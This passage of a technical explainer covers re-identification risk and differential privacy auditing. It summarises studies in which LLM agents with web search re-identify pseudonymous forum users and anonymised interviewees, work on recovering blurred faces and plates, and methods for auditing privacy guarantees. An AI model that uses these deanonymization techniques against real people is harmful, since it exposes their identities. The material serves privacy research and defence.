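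Averages understate the risk to the most exposed people. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) singles out residents who are unique in their census block by sex and age band and also differ from their neighbours in race or ethnicity. If such a person's record were left out, the published tables would give no basis for inferring their race or ethnicity. Alice, the only beekeeper at the clinic, is in a similar position.

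### Linking text to a name

Sweeney's method needs columns that match across datasets, and free text has none. Until recently, linking an anonymous text to a person took hours of skilled work. Language models with web search now do it for little money.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, so the right answers were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 users (67 per cent) correctly and 25 wrongly, at 1 to 4 dollars per profile. People who link their own profiles are not trying to hide, so Lermen and colleagues expect most pseudonymous accounts to be harder to identify. The agent also named 9 of 33 scientists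 from genuinely anonymised interviews about their work, though the team had to judge those matches by hand.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people and removed the names, so the right answers were known. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five strongest of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of interviews. Three models with downloadable weights named the right person in 15 to 28 per cent without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. For six configurations, 89 to 97 per cent of the names given with high confidence were right, so an attacker can discard most of the mistakes by ignoring less confident answers. Everyone in the test had a public web page, and the rates would be lower for people who leave few traces online.

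A test on search data found far fewer matches. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company to share search data with rivals after anonymising it. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, picked 98,501 people who had taken part in events such as conferences and races, built a profile of each from public sources, and looked for their searches in a sample of the data. Google staff checked the suspected matches. The team re-identified 0.094 per cent of its targets, or about 93 people. Each verified match took about three hours and cost €105, which the researchers consider too little to deter an attacker.

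They judged the risk insignificant because the rate was below their threshold of 0.47 per cent, which accounts for contracts and technical controls on the companies that receive the data. A clinic that publishes a model for anyone to download has no such controls. Part of the difference from the other two studies is probably due to the material, because a long interview about someone's job contains many more clues than a few searches.

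### Blurred pictures

Blurring needs care because the feature DP experiments on images used a blurred copy as the public part. Gaussian blur, the standard method, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The blur is reversible if computed exactly, so the blurred copy contains all the information in the original, and a guarantee that leaves the copy public protects nothing. But image software rounds its results, which destroys some of the information.

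*Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), by several of the researchers behind feature DP, tests how much of an obscured image an attacker can recover. It assumes the attacker knows the blurring code. The attacker starts from random noise and adjusts the picture until its blurred version matches the published one. On number plates with a light blur, a plate-reading program recognised 35 per cent of characters before the attack and 88 per cent after it. With a stronger blur, the figures were 26 and 60 per cent. The program scored 22 per cent even when a single average colour replaced the plate, so that is roughly the baseline. The attack did not improve recognition of plates pixelated into a 4 × 4 grid, which stayed at 24.6 per cent.

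Attackers can also identify people from blurred photographs of their faces. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) reported that neural networks could pick out a blurred face from among 40 people more than half the time. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, built a system called Revelio that restores a heavily blurred face with an image generator and compares the result with a reference set of 28,000 photographs. It found the right identity 95.9 per cent of the time if the set contained other pictures of the person. If it did not, the system could still restore a similar-looking face but could not identify the person.

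Even completely removing the face or plate does not make the rest of the picture anonymous. *Privacy Blur* mentions a footballer whose shirt and number identify the player, and excludes such clues from its tests. Backgrounds can also reveal where someone was. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) report that the model Gemini 3.1 Pro located 40.2 per cent of test photographs to within half a kilometre, and 14.6 per cent after their tool had edited out the most revealing details.

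### When the detector makes a mistake

Software usually identifies the private parts of text and images by searching for licence plates, names or phone numbers. Under feature DP, that software defines Ψ. If it misses a plate, the plate becomes part of the public features Ψ(x), every neighbouring dataset contains the same plate, and training may use it without noise. The reported ε stays the same, so readers can't detect the error from it.

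d'Entremont and colleagues did not test the tools that find names and other direct identifiers in searches, but calculated how good they would have to be. The tools must find at least 88 per cent of the identifiers, and preferably 97.6 per cent to allow for errors in the data and in checking. The researchers think current methods can reach the first figure and would struggle with the second. For a company with a million number plates, those rates would leave 120,000 or 24,000 plates in the public part.

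A detector can also work as intended and still leave text that identifies the person. Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, and masked names, places and similar entities with a standard tool. Average accuracy fell only from 75 to 62 per cent, and at least one model still named the person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period.

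They then trained a small model to mark the phrases that earlier attackers had used. Removing those phrases cut average accuracy to 35 per cent and changed less than 3 per cent of the text. This protects against the attacks in the training data, but later attackers may use other clues.

The opposite error is less dangerous. If a detector marks harmless text as private, training adds unnecessary noise, which makes the model worse but exposes no one.

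### What a designer can change

The easiest change is to make the public part coarser. If the clinic's town has 20,000 adults, and there are 80 ages, five postcodes and 100 occupations, there are 40,000 possible combinations. With people spread evenly across them, about 61 per cent would have a combination to themselves. Ten-year age bands would reduce the combinations to 4,000, and fewer than 1 per cent of people would then be unique. Sweeney's census estimates show the same effect for geography. Gender, date of birth and ZIP code together made 87 per cent of Americans unique, compared with 53 per cent when town replaced ZIP code and 18 per cent when county did.

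Real people are not spread evenly, and age bands do not hide the only beekeeper in town. The clinic would have to replace her occupation with something broader, such as "farming". If nine other farm workers then fit her description and one line matches it, the attacker can be at most 23 per cent sure at ε = 1. The broader category makes the model less accurate if, for example, beekeepers test positive unusually often, because the model cannot learn that from "farming" alone.

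For images, the corresponding step is to replace blur with a solid block or a single average colour. *Privacy Blur* reports that training on photographs with faces hidden this way lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, and by about two points in locating people's poses. Text is harder to coarsen. Wen and Li replaced true details with plausible false ones, which cut average accuracy to 34 per cent and defeated every model on 44 of the 143 interviews, but also made the interviews untrue. A new public list can undo even careful coarsening.

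A designer can also make an identifying column private. If the clinic keeps only age band and postcode public, ε covers occupation as well as the test result, and nobody can look for a beekeeper in the release. The noise then has to hide more of each record's gradient, and the model can learn less from noise-free training. Making every column private gives full differential privacy, with its loss of accuracy. The best columns to move first are those that outsiders could match with a list of names, even if the columns aren't sensitive.

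The third choice is to report a record-level guarantee beside the feature-level one. A developer who runs DP-SGD on whole records can quote the same add/remove ε for both. If any step uses the public part without noise, there is generally no finite record-level ε, and the report should say so. To get one, the developer must add noise to the public part too.

For example, the clinic could publish a table of its patients' occupations at ε = 4 and the count of positive results at ε = 1. The release then has a record-level ε of 5 under add/remove. The test result affects only the count, so the ε for the test result is 1. An ε of 5 protects attendance only weakly, because it allows a 5 per cent suspicion that Alice is a patient to rise to 89 per cent. It still limits what the release can reveal about attendance, and the clinic can add it to the ε of later releases. This protection makes the table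 of occupations less accurate.

### A small partial ε or a large full one

Mahloujifar and colleagues argue that feature DP can improve privacy in practice, although it is the weaker definition. Protecting whole records reduces accuracy so much that developers often settle for a very large ε, while a developer who has to protect only one part of each record can use a small ε without losing as much accuracy.

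The argument has force on paper. A developer might have to choose between full differential privacy at ε = 8 and feature DP at ε = 1. For a yes/no secret at even odds, if the attacker knows the public part, the cap is over 99.9 per cent under full differential privacy and 81.6 per cent under feature DP. Full differential privacy also limits membership inference, but at ε = 8 an attacker's 5 per cent suspicion that someone is in the data can still rise to 99.4 per cent, so giving up that limit loses almost nothing.

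The experiment on shopping data is a partial test. Even after training first on the public columns, DP-SGD needed ε = 8 to match the accuracy that the split-loss algorithm reached at ε = 4. For a secret with 100 equally likely values, halving ε lowers the cap from almost 100 per cent to 55 per cent. For a yes/no secret it makes little difference, because both caps are above 99 per cent.

Comparing caps also ignores how well attacks work in practice. DP-SGD at ε = 8 adds noise to everything it learns from a record, and real membership attacks on such models often fail even though the cap allows them to succeed. Feature DP adds no noise to the public part, so an attack on that part may succeed completely. The small partial ε is therefore the better choice when attackers already know who is in the data and what those people's public columns contain, as with an advertising company's own logs.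 Feature DP is the wrong choice for the disease registry at any ε, because membership itself is secret.

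## Testing a guarantee by attack

A coding mistake can make a stated ε false. For example, the noise may be too small for the clipping length, or training may run for more steps than the accountant counted. Testers look for such mistakes by auditing the mechanism. They attack it under controlled conditions and calculate how large ε must be for the attack to succeed as often as it did. If this lower bound on the true ε is above the claimed ε, that is evidence that the claim is false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods.

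### The procedure

Suppose the clinic wants to know how well a training procedure hides Alice's test result. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Prepare two datasets that are identical except that Alice's result is positive in one and negative in the other.
2. Train many models with fresh randomness each time, half on each dataset.
3. Give each model a score that should be higher if it saw the positive record, such as the probability of a positive result that it predicts for Alice's age, postcode and occupation.
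4. Answer "positive" whenever the score exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.
5. Count the false positives (answering "positive" for a model trained on the negative record) and the false negatives (the reverse).
6. Convert the two error rates into a lower bound on ε.

A differential privacy guarantee must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the tester may pick an extreme pair. A canary is a record or gradient that the tester plants for this purpose.

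### From error rates to ε

For Gaussian noise, the trade-off function $G_\mu$ gives the lowest false negative rate (FNR) possible at each false positive rate (FPR). Solving it for μ gives

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FNR}).$$

Suppose a supplier uses every record in every training step, with enough total noise that adding or removing one record gives μ = 1. The supplier correctly reports ε = 4.4 at δ = 0.00001 under add/remove. If Alice's two possible records have opposite gradients, exchanging them gives μ = 2, so the replace-one ε is 10.0 at the same δ.

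The tester trains 1,000 models on each dataset and gets 160 false positives and 160 false negatives. Both rates are 16 per cent, so μ is 0.99 + 0.99, or about 2.0. Because these rates are only estimates, the tester computes a confidence interval for each from the binomial distribution, using the Clopper–Pearson method, and gets 13.8 to 18.4 per cent. The tester uses the upper ends because higher error rates imply less leakage. That gives μ ≥ 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, which the formula for Gaussian noise converts to ε ≥ 8.8 at δ = 0.00001. Each upper end has a 2.5 per cent chance of being too low, so the bound holds with at least 95 per cent confidence.

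Without the Gaussian step, the same error rates show only that ε ≥ ln(0.816/0.184), or 1.5. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) explains why. An ε at δ = 0.00001 depends on outcomes about as rare as 1 in 100,000, which a tester with 2,000 models will almost never see. A tester who knows that the noise is Gaussian can infer the probability of these rare outcomes from common ones. With this method, Nasr and colleagues accurately estimated ε from two training runs when the tester could see every update to the model.

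The Gaussian step can also overstate ε. Randomised response at ε = 1.66 keeps 84 per cent of yes/no labels, so someone who reads the noisy label is wrong 16 per cent of the time, whether the true label is yes or no. The Gaussian formula would give ε ≥ 8.8 for this mechanism too, more than five times the true value. The formula suits DP-SGD, whose trade-off function is close to the Gaussian one.

The threshold has to be fixed in advance because some of the many possible thresholds will look good by luck. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that many earlier audits tried several thresholds and reported the best result without correcting for the choice. Their bounds exceeded the theoretical upper limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods gave bounds 5 to 93 per cent smaller.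 One such method chooses the threshold using some of the models and measures the error rates on the rest.

### The same model under two tests

Suppose the tester audits the same supplier by training half the models with Alice's record and half without it. The shift is half as large, so the attack makes more mistakes, say 310 of each kind in 1,000. The upper end of each interval is 34.0 per cent, which gives μ ≥ 0.83 and ε ≥ 3.5.

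| Test | Errors of each kind, per 1,000 | Lower bound on ε | True ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record present or absent | 310 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Positive record exchanged for negative | 160 | 8.8 | 10.0 |

The code is correct in both cases. The first test measures membership inference and the second measures attribute inference. A clinic that runs only the first would find no evidence against ε = 4.4, and might wrongly apply that limit to an attacker who knows that Alice is a patient. If it runs only the second, it might wrongly accuse the supplier of a bug, because an exchange test can refute only a replace-one ε, which for this supplier is 10.0.

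What the tester exchanges also depends on the guarantee. To audit label DP, the tester changes only the label. To audit feature DP for number plates, the tester swaps one plate for another and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. Testing whether a record is present would be wrong for either guarantee, because neither hides membership.

### Replace-one audits of trained models

Pradhan and colleagues built audits for the exchange of one record. They used five kinds of canary, listed in the table from most artificial to most realistic. The clipping length is $C$.

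| Canary | How the tester makes the pair | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case dataset | Two records with opposite gradients of length $C$, while all other records have zero gradient | The accumulated noisy gradient |
| Planted gradient | Opposite gradients of length $C$, placed in the parameter that moves least in ordinary training | How far that parameter has moved |
| Crafted record | A real record, and an artificial one with the same label, altered until its gradient opposes the first | The difference between the model's outputs for the two records |
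| Mislabelled record | A real record, and the same record with the wrong label whose gradient opposes it most | The same difference |
| Natural record | A real record, and another real one, from data not used in training, whose gradient opposes it most | The same difference |

For the last three, the tester starts from a record on which a model trained without differential privacy has little confidence. The tester knows the model's architecture, the kind of data and the training settings, such as the sampling rate, but does not need the clipping length. In all tests on real data, the tester sees only the model released at the point of the audit, not earlier versions.

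The worst-case audits used 25,000 runs for each estimate, and the others used 2,500 trained models, half with each record. Pradhan and colleagues repeated the worst-case and CIFAR-10 audits three times and averaged the results.

In the worst case, measured leakage exceeded the add/remove ε and closely followed the replace-one ε from the adapted accountant. The next test took an image model pretrained on public pictures and fine-tuned its last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Leakage again exceeded the add/remove ε with planted gradients. It also did so with crafted, mislabelled and natural records when each step used a large share of the data, but attacks using these records were weaker at lower sampling rates and later in training. In a similar test on a text classifier fine-tuned on 5,000 sentences from film reviews, leakage exceeded the add/remove ε with both planted gradients and planted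 records.

Results differed for a network trained from scratch on 50,000 Purchase100 shopping records. Planted gradients still gave values close to the replace-one figure, but canaries restricted to input records never exceeded the add/remove figure. These canaries are sensitive to the random starting point and to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.

An ordinary attacker can plant gradients only in systems where participants send in their own model updates. But the attacker may know two candidate versions of Alice's record, and the mislabelled-record test requires only that and knowledge of the training setup. The attacker applies the attack once, to the released model, and does not need the 2,500 models that the tester trains to measure how often it works.

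The CIFAR-10 result should therefore concern a clinic that fine-tunes a public model on a few hundred patients and uses most of them in every step, because its add/remove ε may not limit what someone can learn about a known patient's result. The average patient is probably less exposed than the canaries, because the tester picked a difficult target and the most revealing of nine wrong labels. The Purchase100 result is more reassuring for large datasets and small batches, but only for the attacks tested. Pradhan and colleagues also found that, at low sampling rates, their estimates were still rising at 2,500 models, so those audits probably understate the leakage.

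### Audits of label protection

The canaries in these audits target training methods that use gradients, and many label DP methods instead randomise the labels before training. For randomised response, Busa-Fekete and colleagues derive exactly how much the noisy labels help an attacker who already knows a person's features. Let $\eta$ be the chance of a positive label given the person's features, and let $\pi = 1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ be the chance that the mechanism flips the label. The gain is

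$$\min(\eta,\,1-\eta) - \pi$$

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. At ε = 1, π is 26.9 per cent. A patient whose features suggest a 40 per cent chance of a positive result loses 13 points of protection. A patient with a 13 per cent chance loses none, because "negative" remains the best guess whatever the noisy label says. On one of their datasets, the average gain at ε = 1 was about 0.1 percentage points, far below the theoretical cap of 46. Their measure is useful for estimating harm in a particular population, but it doesn't give a lower bound on ε and so cannot refute a claimed guarantee.

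Kalemaj and colleagues get such a bound from a single model, without changing its training data. In their real-or-generated test, a fair coin flip decides whether the attacker sees a record's true label or one generated by a second model. Blind guessing is therefore right 50 per cent of the time for every record, so knowing which labels are common doesn't help the attacker. The attacker may decline to guess when uncertain.

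The test used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Across four training methods, the measured ε was 0.4 to 0.9 for models trained at ε = 1, 1.9 to 2.2 at ε = 10, and 2.1 to 2.5 without protection. The attack barely separates the last two cases, so a measured value of about 2 mostly reflects the strength of the attack. On artificial data with randomised response, where the attack has direct access to the noisy labels, the measured and true values were close for ε between 1 and 4.

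The method depends on the second model producing realistic labels. If its labels are unrealistic, the attacker can spot them without using the audited model, and the audit overstates the leakage. Kalemaj and colleagues also report the best result over many choices of how often to guess. Dorseuil and colleagues criticise this practice, although a fixed choice gave similar results.

The theorem covers any private part of a record, so it can be used to audit feature DP, but the experiments test only labels. A classifier can generate plausible labels. To audit the protection of number plates, a tester would need a generator whose plates look as real as those in the training photographs. For a table with several private columns, the generator would have to reproduce the relationships between them.

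### Audits that need one training run or none

Few organisations can train a large model 2,500 times, but in 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit with one training run. The tester flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the tester guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and skips the rest. If δ = 0, each guess can be right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. So 95 correct guesses out of 100 show that ε ≥ 2.2 with 95 per cent confidence. Even 100 correct guesses would show only that ε ≥ 3.5, because the tester could still get them all right by luck.

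Canaries placed in the same model can also interfere with each other, meaning that one canary changes another's score. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that this interference is the main limit on one-run audits. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, reduce it by designing canaries that the model represents in unrelated directions. Their canaries gave higher leakage estimates than earlier canary designs for one-run audits, with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

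In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept each canary's full score instead of reducing it to a guess, and fit one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones. They compared this audit with the original one-run audit and a later version by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri. They ran all three on models with a claimed ε of 8, some of which had deliberate errors in the training code.

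| Training code | True ε | Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski | Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the clipping length | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as accounted for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit detects an error if its figure exceeds 8. The original method detected none of the three errors, the second detected two, and the newest detected all three. The newest method needs access to the noisy gradient at every step, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. It also relies on the scores following bell curves, which the researchers checked for DP-SGD. All three audits test whether canaries are present, so they measure membership and cannot show whether an add/remove ε is small enough to protect a known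 patient's result.

Outside auditors often cannot influence training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) audits a finished model using records known to be in its training data and others known to be outside it. The two groups can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, vocabulary alone can separate them. An uncorrected audit would then report leakage even for a mechanism that ignores its data and has ε = 0. Cebere and colleagues estimate how well the records alone reveal membership and correct for that. The correction works only if the two groups' distributions overlap enough and the estimate is accurate.

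### What a failed attack shows

A valid audit at 95 per cent confidence wrongly flags a correct mechanism at most 5 per cent of the time, but the confidence level does not limit how often the audit misses a faulty one. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an audit that finds no violation assures programmers and clients, at some confidence level, that the implementation satisfies its guarantee. In the table above, the original one-run audit gave 5.5 for a model whose true ε was 22.

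A failed attack shows that one attacker, with a particular level of access and number of observations, did not succeed often enough to contradict the claim. Better canaries, more models or access to the gradients might change the result. The number of observations also limits how much privacy loss an attack can demonstrate, as the example of 100 perfect guesses shows.

A failed attack is more informative if testers also run it on a model without protection. If the attack reveals a lot from the unprotected model and little from the private one, the noise is probably stopping it. If it fails on both, as label inference nearly did on Criteo's advertising data, the test provides almost no evidence about the guarantee. An audit can check the proof and the code but can't replace them, because only a proof and correct code can establish an upper limit on ε.

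### Signs that a report tested the wrong threat

- The report promises to protect people's answers, but the tester only added and removed records. If the list of participants is public, the test measured how well the mechanism hides something that everyone already knows.
- The tester exchanged records but compared the result with an add/remove ε. A higher figure may then come from correct code.
- The tester exchanged Alice's record for a different person's. Telling two people apart is often much easier than telling Alice with a positive result from Alice with a negative one.
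- The report gives the accuracy of an attribute attack without the accuracy of imputation on the same people.
- The report cites a label audit as evidence that nobody can tell who was in the data, although label DP doesn't hide that.
- The tester exchanged one document or one clinic visit, while each person contributed dozens.
- The tester could only send queries to the model, but the organisation plans to publish its weights.
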